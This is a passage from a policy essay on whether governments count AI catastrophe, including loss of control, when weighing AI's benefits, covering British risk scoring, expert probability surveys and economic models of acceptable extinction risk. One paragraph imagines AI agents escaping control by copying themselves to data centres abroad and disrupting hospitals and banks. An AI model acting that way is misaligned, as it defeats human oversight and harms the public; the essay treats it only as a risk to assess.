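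The guardrails address that danger, but they depend on other governments and will take time. The G20's leaders do not meet under Britain's presidency until November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports that the Institute found the length of cyber tasks AI can complete on its own had been doubling every eight months, and that by February the doubling time had fallen to under five months. At one doubling every five months, AI could handle tasks about five times as long by the time the leaders meet.

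The first guardrail, that AI must do what people want, is also stricter than it sounds. If nobody knows how to make sure that a model always acts as its developers intend, no frontier model fully meets it. A government that applied it literally would have to stop companies from releasing these models, and perhaps from using them internally. If ministers mean that AI should do what people want nearly all of the time, they have to set limits on how often and how badly it may fail, and their warnings include none.

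The fourth guardrail is partly about public confidence, which, like the trust that officials valued in 2023, can rise without AI becoming any safer.

### Growth and safety in the same statements

Ministers promoted AI while presenting these measures and did not say how they had weighed its benefits against its risks. In the 30 November statement, Burnham said AI could transform healthcare, create good jobs and drive growth, and gave his Cabinet committee the task of unlocking AI's opportunities while managing it safely. In October, Narayan told Parliament that the government wanted Britain to stay "at the forefront of AI innovation" so that it could seize the opportunities and protect the public.

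Neither statement weighs the benefits of faster AI development against the danger, or against the drawbacks of the safety measures. Many of the measures involve little trade-off. For example, Narayan reported that two pilot programmes had used AI to find and fix 1,352 weaknesses in government software. Such work makes services safer without slowing research.

The aims conflict when a safeguard delays a model or drives a developer away. Britain already has to negotiate for access to the models it wants to test. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the Institute. Narayan said in October that he had been working with companies and the US government to keep the Institute's access to models before their release. A minister who also wants these companies to invest has a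 reason not to press them too hard to accept inspection. Burnham's new committee could settle such conflicts, but governments do not normally publish Cabinet committee papers.

A risk counts in a decision if different odds would have changed that decision. Ministers counted loss of control in this sense when they set safety priorities, since new evidence led them to seek an international agreement and create a Cabinet committee. Their two statements do not show that the risk had a similar effect on their policy of promoting AI. In neither statement did ministers indicate how likely loss of control would have to become before the government preferred slower development to faster growth.

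### How the National Risk Register scores disasters

The British government already scores disasters that are unlikely and hard to predict. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register* is the public version of a classified assessment of dangers such as floods, pandemics and attacks on infrastructure. For each danger, officials describe a reasonable worst case, which is the worst version they find plausible after excluding highly unlikely variations.

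Officials then estimate the chance that this scenario will happen within five years, or two years for a deliberate attack. They place that estimate in one of five bands: under 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and over 25%. They also score the scenario's impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic), based on deaths, economic losses, disruption to essential services and other effects. A pandemic is in the 5–25% band and scores 5 for impact. Nobody can measure the chance of a pandemic precisely either, but the bands let officials make a rough judgement that others can question.

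Neither the 2023 nor the 2025 edition gives loss of control such a score. In 2023 officials treated AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term problem rather than a single event, and gave misinformation and reduced economic competitiveness as examples. The 2025 edition left chronic risks to a separate analysis. A separate analysis makes sense for problems that build up slowly, such as misinformation, but an AI system that escaped human control and disabled a power grid would be a single event.

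### What an entry for loss of control would need

Officials would first have to agree on what they were scoring. An MP asked how the technology department defined loss of control and whether other departments shared the definition. Narayan's answer in March, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), began by referring to models that behave in "unintended or unforeseen ways". That describes how loss of control could start, but a register entry would also need a specific outcome. For example, agents might copy themselves to data centres in several countries, and engineers might need three weeks to remove them while hospitals and banks worked without their main computers.

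Neither of the register's two time limits fits such a scenario well. Officials judge the likelihood of an attack partly from the attacker's intentions and abilities, and that of an accident mainly from past events and scientific models. Loss of control may begin as an accident, but the AI system could then adapt to attempts to stop it, much as an attacker would. The five-year limit is probably the better choice, with evidence from tests and near misses used in place of a historical record.

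One public estimate shows how the scoring could work. AJ Bell reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would pose a "species-ending risk" within ten years above 10%. MPs asked Burnham about this, and he acknowledged risks to national security. If the chance were exactly 10% over ten years and equally spread over time, the chance over five years would be

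1 − √(1 − 0.10) = 5.1%

which is just inside the band for a pandemic. If most of the danger lay in the second five years, the figure would fall into a lower band. An official who thought Hubinger far too pessimistic and preferred a chance of one in a million would choose the lowest band, and would have to defend that choice to colleagues.

The register would still handle extinction poorly. The top impact score has no upper limit, so a pandemic that killed 840,000 people in Britain, the worst case in the 2023 edition, would score the same 5 as an event that killed everyone in the country, about 80 times as many people. The lowest likelihood band has no lower limit, so it includes both one in a thousand and one in a million. Officials who set aside highly unlikely variations might also exclude extinction before they scored anything. They could address these problems with one entry for a serious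 but limited incident and another for a global catastrophe, as long as they explained in words how much worse the second would be.

### Acting without a number

The government has a good argument for acting before it has an estimate of how likely loss of control is. Many precautions cost little compared with the harm they might prevent, so they are worth taking across a wide range of probabilities. If losing control of AI would cost £20 trillion, spending £500 million on prevention would be worthwhile if it cut the chance by at least one in 40,000. Ministers who put the chance at 1% and those who put it at 10% could both approve the money. Debating which figure was right would take time, and the testing the money funds may produce better evidence.

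A number can also mislead, because ministers might repeat a published figure of 0.5% for years after the models had changed, and people might trust it as much as a flood forecast. In his October speech, Narayan recalled that Parliament created a factory inspectorate in 1833, with only four inspectors, because earlier laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. He wanted the state to build similar expertise on AI. The comparison supports hiring people to investigate before anyone has measured the danger. It is less useful for deciding how much of AI's benefits to give up, because nobody has yet seen a permanent loss of control, while MPs in 1833 could see children working in the mills.

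The estimated probability of catastrophe matters much more for expensive decisions. Suppose ministers considered a restriction that would cost Britain £47 billion, the most the government has said AI could add to the economy in a year. If a catastrophe caused the same £20 trillion loss, the restriction would have to cut the chance of one by about one in 425 to justify its cost. A minister who put the whole risk at one in a thousand would have to reject the restriction even if it removed the danger completely, while a minister who put the risk at one in ten could reasonably accept it. If neither states a figure, both may support "guardrails" and not discover that they disagree until a company asks permission to release a model.

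Calling safety an "overriding" or "non-negotiable" priority conceals this disagreement. Taken literally, it would mean that no amount of growth could justify any added risk. But the government still encourages companies to develop and use more capable AI, so it accepts some risk in return for the benefits, as governments do with roads and medicines. Ministers could say so without claiming to know the exact odds. They could publish a range of odds and say which test results would move them towards one end of it, and what they would then be willing to delay.

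## What the cases share, and the reasons for leaving catastrophe out

The governments in the seven cases made claims about quite different things, but almost all of them left catastrophe out when they compared benefits and risks.

| Case | Object of the claim | Baseline | Source of the benefit figures | Harms given a value | Treatment of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's 2023 impact assessment | Rules for AI | No new British AI law | Experts' guesses about public trust | None in the total | Mentioned, but left out of the choice between options |
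| EU AI Act and its 2026 amendment | A law, then its delay | No EU AI law, then the Act on time | For the delay, a company survey and older cost estimates | None | Left out in 2021; no assessment of the duties added later |
| US rules for federal agencies | One use of AI | Since 2025, the agency's existing process | Agencies' own measurements or descriptions | None required | Left out, unless the tool itself could cause it |
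| White House economic case | Faster AI development | No AI, or a Chinese lead | Nine growth forecasts | None | Left out of the case for speed |
| Summit declarations | AI as a technology, if well managed | None stated | None | None | Named in 2023, absent in 2026 |
| British and Australian AI plans | Wide adoption of AI | Little or no adoption | The IMF, a consultancy and the Productivity Commission | None | Left out |
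| Britain's 2026 warnings | AI as a technology, and measures to control it | None stated | No new figures | None | Counted in safety policy, but not in policy on growth |

None of these governments published a total that included harm AI does to people. Leaving out harm makes AI look better in a growth forecast, and leaving out the harm that rules would prevent makes the rules look worse in an appraisal, so both omissions favour less restriction. They need not be deliberate, since companies know what they spend on compliance but nobody can count the accidents that rules prevent.

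Officials also tended to praise AI in general before judging something narrower. For example, the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) mentions AI's "strong potential" and then compares only ways of regulating it.

The cases differ most in whether a greater danger could have changed the decision. It could have under the 2024 American rule for individual tools, and it did in British safety policy in 2026, but it could not have in most of the other cases.

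Officials seldom explained why they left catastrophe out. There are at least five arguments for the omission, and some of the best versions come from academics rather than governments.

### No probability can be justified

Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not rely on estimates of existential risk, such as the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Their argument is roughly this:

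1. A government that restricts people's freedom or imposes large costs on them must be able to justify its reasons.
2. It can justify a probability from past cases, from a reliable theory or from the forecaster's record.
3. For extinction caused by AI, it has none of these.
4. Governments should therefore not base costly policies on estimates of that probability.

An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, but no past event resembles losing control of a superintelligent machine. Theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. For example, scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to work out how often a catastrophic one should happen. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop.

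A forecaster's record is also almost no evidence of skill at predicting rare disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. Telling which forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring method and about a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate some dangers by a factor of ten thousand and still have an excellent record.

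This is a strong argument against treating any single number as a measurement, but it doesn't justify leaving catastrophe out, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't say that it does. They want governments to adopt policies that would help across a range of estimates, even if the risk turned out to be negligible. An official who omits catastrophe must also assume that a loss without a justified probability should count for nothing. That amounts to giving it a probability of zero, which nobody has justified either. In its *FAQ* answering critics of its surveys, the research group AI Impacts similarly argues that a government deciding whether to rush or regulate a technology is already betting on a guess about its benefits and harms.

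How much officials assume when they leave catastrophe out depends on what they are claiming. To compare two rules, they need only assume that catastrophe is equally likely under both, but to say that AI will do more good than harm, they must assume that catastrophe won't happen.

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, because the state should not limit freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But a government that speeds up AI with permits and public money also imposes something on its citizens, and some of them reasonably reject the belief that it is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. As a reader objected in a comment on the essay, it is hard to be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk.

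### What experts estimate

Researchers have collected many estimates anyway, and the spread among them shows how far anyone can rely on a single estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, spent months trying to persuade one another. A year later AI Impacts surveyed people who had published in leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports the results.

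Two more recent projects used expert panels. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds and let them see one another's reasons between rounds. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced a panel of 339 chosen experts who make monthly forecasts. The panel's forecasts of disaster appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

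| Survey | Who answered | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | AI experts and superforecasters | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 3% (AI experts), 0.38% (superforecasters) |
| Researcher survey, October 2023 | 1,321 of 2,778 researchers; 15% response rate | "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", no time limit | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
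| Three-round panel, late 2025 | Experts on each risk, from a panel of 272 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm by 2030, from AI's dangerous capabilities | Mean 21.5% |
| Monthly panel, May–June 2026 | Experts from the chosen panel | AI kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years, at some time before 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

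Much of the spread in these estimates comes from different definitions of catastrophe. The experts who gave 21.5% were asked about a disaster that killed a million people or cost $100 billion. The monthly panel was asked about one that killed about 800 million, and put the chance of that by 2030 at 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress. For an AI disaster that killed 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, the same panel's median estimate was 62% by 2050. Two ministers who quote "20% by 2030" and "1% by 2030" may therefore be relying on experts who agree with each other.

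People give different probabilities for the same outcome depending on how the question is worded. The 2023 survey gave randomly chosen groups different versions of the question about extinction or disempowerment. The median answer was 5% for any cause involving AI, but 10% for the narrower case in which people cannot control it. The narrower case can't be more likely than the broader one, so at least some of the difference comes from the phrasing. AI Impacts also cites an experiment in which people gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower when they saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts knows of only one such result.

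The response rate is another reason to doubt the survey's median. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and 15% took part, compared with 4% for a later survey of similar size. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused because he thought the questions presupposed an existential threat. If many sceptics did the same, the median is too high. But the invitation didn't mention risk, and respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5%.

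Selection can matter far more than this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who chose to attend a Harvard talk on the subject gave an average estimate of 50.5% beforehand. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models answered the extinction question. Models learn from what people have written, so their answers add little independent evidence.

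These surveys support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that nobody can name the right probability of catastrophe, but they don't support setting it at zero. Some experts who worry about catastrophe still expect AI to turn out well. Sandkühler and colleagues found that 68% of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, yet 48% of those optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. In spring 2026, 57.5% of the monthly panel's experts expected AI to benefit the United States over the next 20 years, against 42% of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). A person can therefore agree with governments about the most likely result and still think the chance of disaster is too large to leave out.

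Officials therefore have reason to use a range when they can't justify a single probability. They could define the disaster and the period, calculate the result at probabilities of 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and show where the recommendation changes. Ministers would learn less from words alone. According to the Harvard Kennedy School, Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, says that "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80%. People misjudge numbers too. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. If officials publish a range, others can at least notice such a mistake.

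### The same test for forecasts of benefits

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI's economic effects because forecasters can build a track record on frequent events and because mistakes do less damage. Their reasoning works well for forecasts of next year's productivity, but less well for forecasts of the distant benefits that make AI sound revolutionary. Narayanan is also one of Murphy's co-authors on the monthly panel.

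In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the panel's median forecast for American life expectancy in 2100 is 95 years if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. Long records of life expectancy help with the slow case. In the rapid case, AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work by 2030. No past case resembles that, and no one can check the forecast for more than 70 years. If these reasons justify rejecting an estimate of extinction, they also justify rejecting this forecast.

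The European Commission applied a strict standard fairly evenly to good and bad effects in the draft table of benefits it gave its scrutiny board. It labelled both benefits to citizens, fewer risks and more beneficial uses of AI, "Not quantifiable". It labelled benefits to businesses, such as greater trust, "Not directly quantifiable", so officials could in theory calculate them with more data or many assumptions. Elsewhere in the assessment, however, the Commission did cite a growth forecast.

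Other assessments were less balanced. The Council of Economic Advisers included a forecast of growth from AGI but no estimate of its harms, and British ministers gave a figure for AI's benefits but no range for loss of control.

An official could insist on strong evidence and drop all long-range figures, or accept weak evidence and give ranges for both benefits and harms. An official who kept the growth forecast but left out catastrophe would have to show that the forecast has better evidence. Officials can show this for modest gains from tools already in use, but not for a transformed economy.

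### One country and a global risk

Foreign companies build most of the frontier models used in Britain or Australia, so a rule in either country may barely affect the chance of a global catastrophe. If so, officials can leave catastrophe out of the comparison without changing the result.

Governments have good reason to leave catastrophe out when they appraise rules for recruitment software or exam marking, because those rules would have little effect on the risk. That reason does not apply to the United States, where most of the leading developers are based and policy could change the risk considerably.

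Even in smaller countries, a risk that is "almost unchanged" has still changed slightly. British officials already have to report tiny contributions to climate change, another global danger. The standard form that DSIT filled in for its AI rules has a field for the change in greenhouse gas emissions, although hardly any single British measure could noticeably affect the climate. DSIT entered "NA". The form has no such field for catastrophic risk from technology.

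The larger problem is that if every country reasons this way, all of them can end up worse off than if they had cooperated, even though each national appraisal is correct. Suppose 20 countries can each spend £1 billion to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, and the catastrophe would cost each of them £2 trillion. A country acting alone avoids only £200 million in expected losses, so it does not spend the money. If all 20 act, the chance falls by 0.2 points and each country avoids £4 billion in expected losses for its £1 billion.

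The small effect of one country's policy is therefore a reason to appraise catastrophe jointly with other countries. Saeri and colleagues note that most AI laws apply within one country, whereas cyberattacks, weapons and competition between developers cross borders. Governments could have commissioned a joint appraisal at any of the four summits, but the scientific report that followed Bletchley was not an appraisal of this kind.

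### Tiny probabilities and vast losses

Some people fear that catastrophe would swamp every other consideration once officials let it into the calculation. The argument goes as follows:

1. Officials should weigh a loss by multiplying it by its probability.
2. Extinction would be an almost limitless loss, since it would prevent the lives of everyone who might ever be born.
3. Even a minuscule probability of extinction would then outweigh all ordinary costs and benefits.
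4. Officials could justify any policy by saying that it might slightly reduce the risk, so they should leave extinction out.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare this way of thinking to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of infinite happiness outweighs any finite loss.

The absurd result depends on the limitless loss in the second step, so officials can avoid it by setting a limit. If they value extinction at £1,000 trillion, a one-in-a-billion chance of it adds only £1 million to the expected loss, which would rarely change a decision. A one-in-a-hundred chance adds £10 trillion. With a finite loss, officials can use the calculation to separate far-fetched fears from serious ones, unless the possible losses grow faster than their probabilities shrink.

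A mere possibility also doesn't favour one policy over another. Slowing AI might slightly lower the chance of extinction, or slightly raise it by letting a less careful developer take the lead. Officials need some evidence about which effect is larger before they can use the size of the loss to choose a policy.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the argument when the losses are finite. They write that with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% chance of catastrophe would imply drastic measures, such as stopping AI development. But those measures would not be absurd if the 1% estimate were right, so their real objection is the earlier one about evidence, that no one has shown the estimate to be right.

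The remaining argument is that the most extreme losses need special treatment. A government could cap the value it assigns to any loss and ignore probabilities below, say, one in a million, as long as it treated improbable benefits the same way. This rule would exclude many imaginary disasters, but not one to which both groups in the 2022 tournament gave a median chance of more than one in 300.

### Economists and security agencies

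It might seem sensible to leave catastrophe to security agencies and keep it out of economic appraisals. An economist can estimate what it costs a firm to keep records, but not how easily a model could help someone make a pathogen. Security agencies have the technical staff and secret intelligence to judge that, and they know which details would help an attacker.

Britain divides the work in roughly this way, having prepared its assessment of the capabilities and risks of advanced AI separately from the appraisal of its AI rules. In its 2024 reply to the consultation on those rules, the UK government said it had been the first in the world to formally publish such an assessment.

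The division works only if somebody combines the two judgements before the government decides. Security officials may know that a model is dangerous, and economists may know what a delay would cost, but neither group alone can say whether to delay it. Britain's 2023 assessment shows what can go wrong. DSIT described the danger of AGI, but it had no agency finding that could rule out or favour an option.

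Catastrophe is an economic matter as well as a security one. When Saeri and colleagues asked experts which parts of the economy were most vulnerable to AI risks, they named information and finance as well as national security. An attack that stopped payments for a month, for example, would be both a security failure and an economic disaster.

This argument supports treating catastrophe separately, provided the results reach the people who decide. An agency could keep its evidence secret and still give ministers a range of probabilities for each option, or set a condition that any option must meet, such as protecting the most capable models against theft. Economists could then compare the options that meet it.

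### The lives that delay would cost

Supporters of faster AI argue that if AI brings cures and economic growth, slowing it down will delay them, and some people will die who would otherwise have lived. They say a government that slowed AI down for fear of catastrophe would be accepting these fairly certain deaths to guard against a speculative danger.

Growth is the weaker part of this argument. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts expect rich economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with about 2% in recent decades. They expect developing economies to grow by close to 6%, roughly the rate of the 2000s. They also expect life satisfaction worldwide to stay almost flat, however fast AI improves.

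The health benefits are harder to dismiss. In 2023, about 2.5 million people died of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS or malaria. The experts' median forecast for 2050 is 1.65 million deaths if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. If that gap of 1.15 million deaths a year lasted from 2050 to 2100, rapid progress would prevent about 58 million deaths from these three diseases. Many forecasters doubted that new treatments would help much in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep death rates high.

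The same panel put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. If such a disaster killed 800 million people, the extra eight percentage points would amount to 64 million expected deaths. The comparison is rough, because it combines medians from separate questions and no actual policy is a choice between these two scenarios. A short delay would postpone the cures rather than cancel them, and might remove only part of the danger. Cures for cancer and heart disease would favour speed, but a disaster that killed everyone would make the expected loss ten times as large.

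Because the two figures are so close, leaving either one out would determine the conclusion. The deaths that delay would cause belong in the calculation, but officials can't conclude from them that speed is worth the risk without also estimating a range for the deaths that speed might cause.

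## Calculations that include catastrophe

Officials can include a catastrophe in a comparison without first agreeing on how likely it is. If an action brings a benefit B but might cause a loss L, the expected loss exceeds the benefit when the probability of the loss is above B/L. A safety measure that costs C is worth having if it reduces that probability by more than C/L. Officials then only have to judge whether the true figure is above or below the break-even point, which is often easier than estimating it.

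### What Britain's strictest option would have had to achieve

In Britain's 2023 impact assessment of AI regulation, the net present value of a central regulator was £7,159 million lower than that of the statutory duty DSIT preferred. The following illustrative calculation shows how much the central regulator would have had to reduce the risk of catastrophe to make up the difference.

The official British value of preventing a fatality is roughly £2 million in 2019 prices, the same price year that DSIT used. With about 67 million residents, the loss if everyone in Britain died would be

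67 million × £2 million = £134 trillion

and the break-even cut in the probability of that loss is

£7,159 million / £134 trillion = 0.0053%, or about 1 in 19,000

The central regulator would therefore have been worth its extra cost if it made the death of everyone in Britain less likely by 1 in 19,000, even with no other advantage over the statutory duty.

This threshold does not change much under other reasonable assumptions. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) sets a discount rate of 1.5% a year for effects on health and life, instead of 3.5%, so the threshold is about 1 in 16,000 if the deaths would have come at the end of the ten years. It ranges from about 1 in 33,000 to 1 in 6,400 using the lowest and highest numbers of affected firms and high-risk systems that DSIT tested.

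A cut of 1 in 19,000 sounds easy to achieve, but whether it is depends on how large the risk was to begin with.

| Chance of extinction under the statutory duty | Share of it that the central regulator would have to remove |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 53% |
| 0.005% or less | More than all of it |

The reduction in risk might have been zero, since officials had not designed the central regulator's rules around frontier models and most frontier developers were abroad. In that case, no value placed on human life could justify the rules as protection against catastrophe. A narrower rule is easier to justify by this calculation. If a rule aimed only at frontier developers cost £100 million, it would break even if it cut the risk by about 1 in 1.3 million.

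### How much risk growth is worth

The British sum treats every pound of benefit as equally valuable. That is reasonable for £7 billion spread over a country, but not for a technology that might make everyone many times richer, because an extra pound matters less to people who already have a lot. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford University economist Charles Jones modelled that case to work out how much risk of extinction a government should accept in return for much faster growth, if it cared only about people's welfare.

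In his first version, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Jones estimated that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. Using AI for another year is then worthwhile as long as

10% > δ × (value of a year of life / yearly consumption)

If the risk, δ, is 1%, the right-hand side is 6%, so people should use AI. Doubling δ to 2% raises the right-hand side to 12%, so they should not start. Jones chose both values of δ only for illustration.

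People who do start should eventually stop, because as they grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare and they would give up more of it to stay alive. In the example with δ at 1%, they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption. How soon that happens depends on γ (gamma), which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls. Doubling a person's consumption halves the value of their next dollar if γ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2.

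With γ at 1, people should use AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer if they survived but carry a one-in-three risk of extinction. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, which would make them 57% richer if they survived and carry a 4% risk of extinction.

In his second version, Jones made the risk a single gamble at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live 100 years on average. The table shows the largest risk of extinction worth accepting in four scenarios. The "unlimited" columns assume that AI immediately makes consumption infinite.

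| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and 200-year lives | Unlimited consumption and 200-year lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 7.1% because, with γ at 2, welfare has a ceiling. On Jones's scale, being dead scores 0, a year at today's consumption scores 6 and a year with unlimited consumption scores 7. Moving from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of at most one in seven, or 14%. But ordinary growth would deliver half of that gain anyway, after discounting, so the limit falls to 7.1%.

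The benefit of longer lives has no such ceiling. An extra year of life is worth as much to a rich person as any other year, and it is the same kind of good that extinction would take away. If AI doubled life expectancy, the acceptable risk with γ at 2 would rise from 4.9% to 29%. This gives some support to people who argue for developing AI quickly to speed up medical progress, but the result depends on Jones's assumption that AI would permanently halve the death rate, which would take far more than a few new drugs.

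Giving the future more weight can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. When Jones gave later years much more weight, the acceptable risk for unlimited consumption with γ at 2 fell from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. In the case where AI also doubles life expectancy, the same change raised the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%, because future people would live longer too.

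No one has measured γ precisely, and British officials do not use the cautious values. HM Treasury assumes a γ of 1 in its discount rate, close to the value at which a one-in-three chance of extinction is acceptable in Jones's model. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review for the Treasury, recommended 1.25, which in Jones's formula gives a limit of about 17% on acceptable extinction risk for 10% growth. Neither figure was chosen with extinction in mind. The limit also depends on the value of life. If people valued a year of life at three times their consumption instead of six, the 4.9% limit would rise to 8.7%.

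Jones found that poorer people would accept larger risks than rich people because they gain more from extra consumption. A poor country could therefore favour fast AI development and a rich one caution without either being mistaken, although both would face the same danger.

Jones left out governments' options to fund safety research or wait until the risk is lower. If a five-year delay would halve a 4% risk, accepting it now could be a mistake even when the model's limit is 4.9%. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds a pause for safety work to the model, and shows that the case for accepting high risks weakens if the economy can also grow without advanced AI. Jones also treated a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think extinction is worse and would set lower limits.

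### How much to spend on prevention

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumed that companies would develop AI and calculated how much a country should spend on making it safer. Jones started from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's yearly GDP per person of about $85,000.

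How much of that sum to spend depends on how far spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main case, a 1% risk of extinction arrives after ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows how changing one assumption affects the result.

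| Assumption | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation, as large as today's population, also counts | 29.5% |

Under some assumptions, the best amount to spend is zero. If the risk in the main case were 0.1% instead of 1%, even the first dollar spent would exceed the value of the safety it provided. Jones ran the model ten million times with random values, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs, but zero in a third.

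One percent of Britain's GDP would be about £30 billion a year. The £500 million in its 2026 Budget for AI testing, cyber defences and protecting public services is less than a fiftieth of that. But there is no good evidence on how much spending reduces the risk, so Jones had to assume a figure. A government could not find enough qualified researchers to spend 15.8% of GDP on AI safety, and the last billions would probably achieve much less than the first. The model is more useful for deciding whether to increase a small budget than for choosing the size of a very large one.

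Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, costed a specific programme instead. It includes vaccine research, early detection of new pathogens, measures against nuclear war and research on AI safety. They argued that it passes the tests that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution:

1. The programme would cost less than $400 billion over ten years.
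2. It would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.
3. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine Americans, so the programme would save about 181,500 American lives on average.
4. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, that is $646 billion, which is more than the cost.

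Every value after the second step is deliberately cautious. With a life valued at $11.8 million, a discount rate of 3% and a 0.5-point cut in risk, the benefits would be more than 20 times the cost.

The argument depends mainly on the second step, for which Shulman and Thornley had no direct measurement. They asked readers to picture all the ways the world might turn out, given what people know today, and judged that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. With their other figures unchanged, the programme breaks even if it prevents a catastrophe in about 1 in 1,600, so its costs would exceed its benefits if its true effect were more than about 40% smaller than they estimated.

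AI safety accounts for at most $10 billion of the programme, and much of the rest would go to preventing pandemics. Shulman and Thornley argued that the pandemic measures are worth their cost even if they only prevent outbreaks as bad as Covid-19. That makes the whole programme easier to defend but does not show that the AI part works. Using the same cautious values, spending $10 billion on AI safety would cover its cost if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

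Shulman and Thornley also wanted to separate the case for prevention from longtermism, the view that protecting the very long-term future should be a priority, because voters would not accept the extreme costs it can justify. About 80% of the years of life saved in the calculation belong to Americans already alive. Those years are worth about $517 billion, so the programme's benefits exceed its cost even if future generations are given no weight.

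Both calculations use a value of life that economists infer from how people respond to small risks, such as the extra pay they demand for dangerous jobs. A person who would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk of death may not be able to pay $100,000 to avoid a one-in-100 risk. This is a bigger problem for Jones, who applied the value to a risk of 1%, than for Shulman and Thornley, whose programme would cut each American's risk by about one in 1,800.

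### Waiting when damage cannot be undone

Governments can also reduce risk by letting a new technology spread slowly while they learn whether it is dangerous. *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024), calculates how slowly it should spread. Acemoglu's forecast of AI's benefits, the starting point for Australia's A$116 billion estimate, was low, but this model assumes that the new technology raises growth permanently.

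Each part of the economy can use either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have very harmful uses, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a disaster. When a disaster comes, some sectors cannot switch back and go on suffering the damage. It is best for a sector to adopt the new technology only once

extra output now > chance of a disaster soon × chance of being unable to switch back × lasting loss

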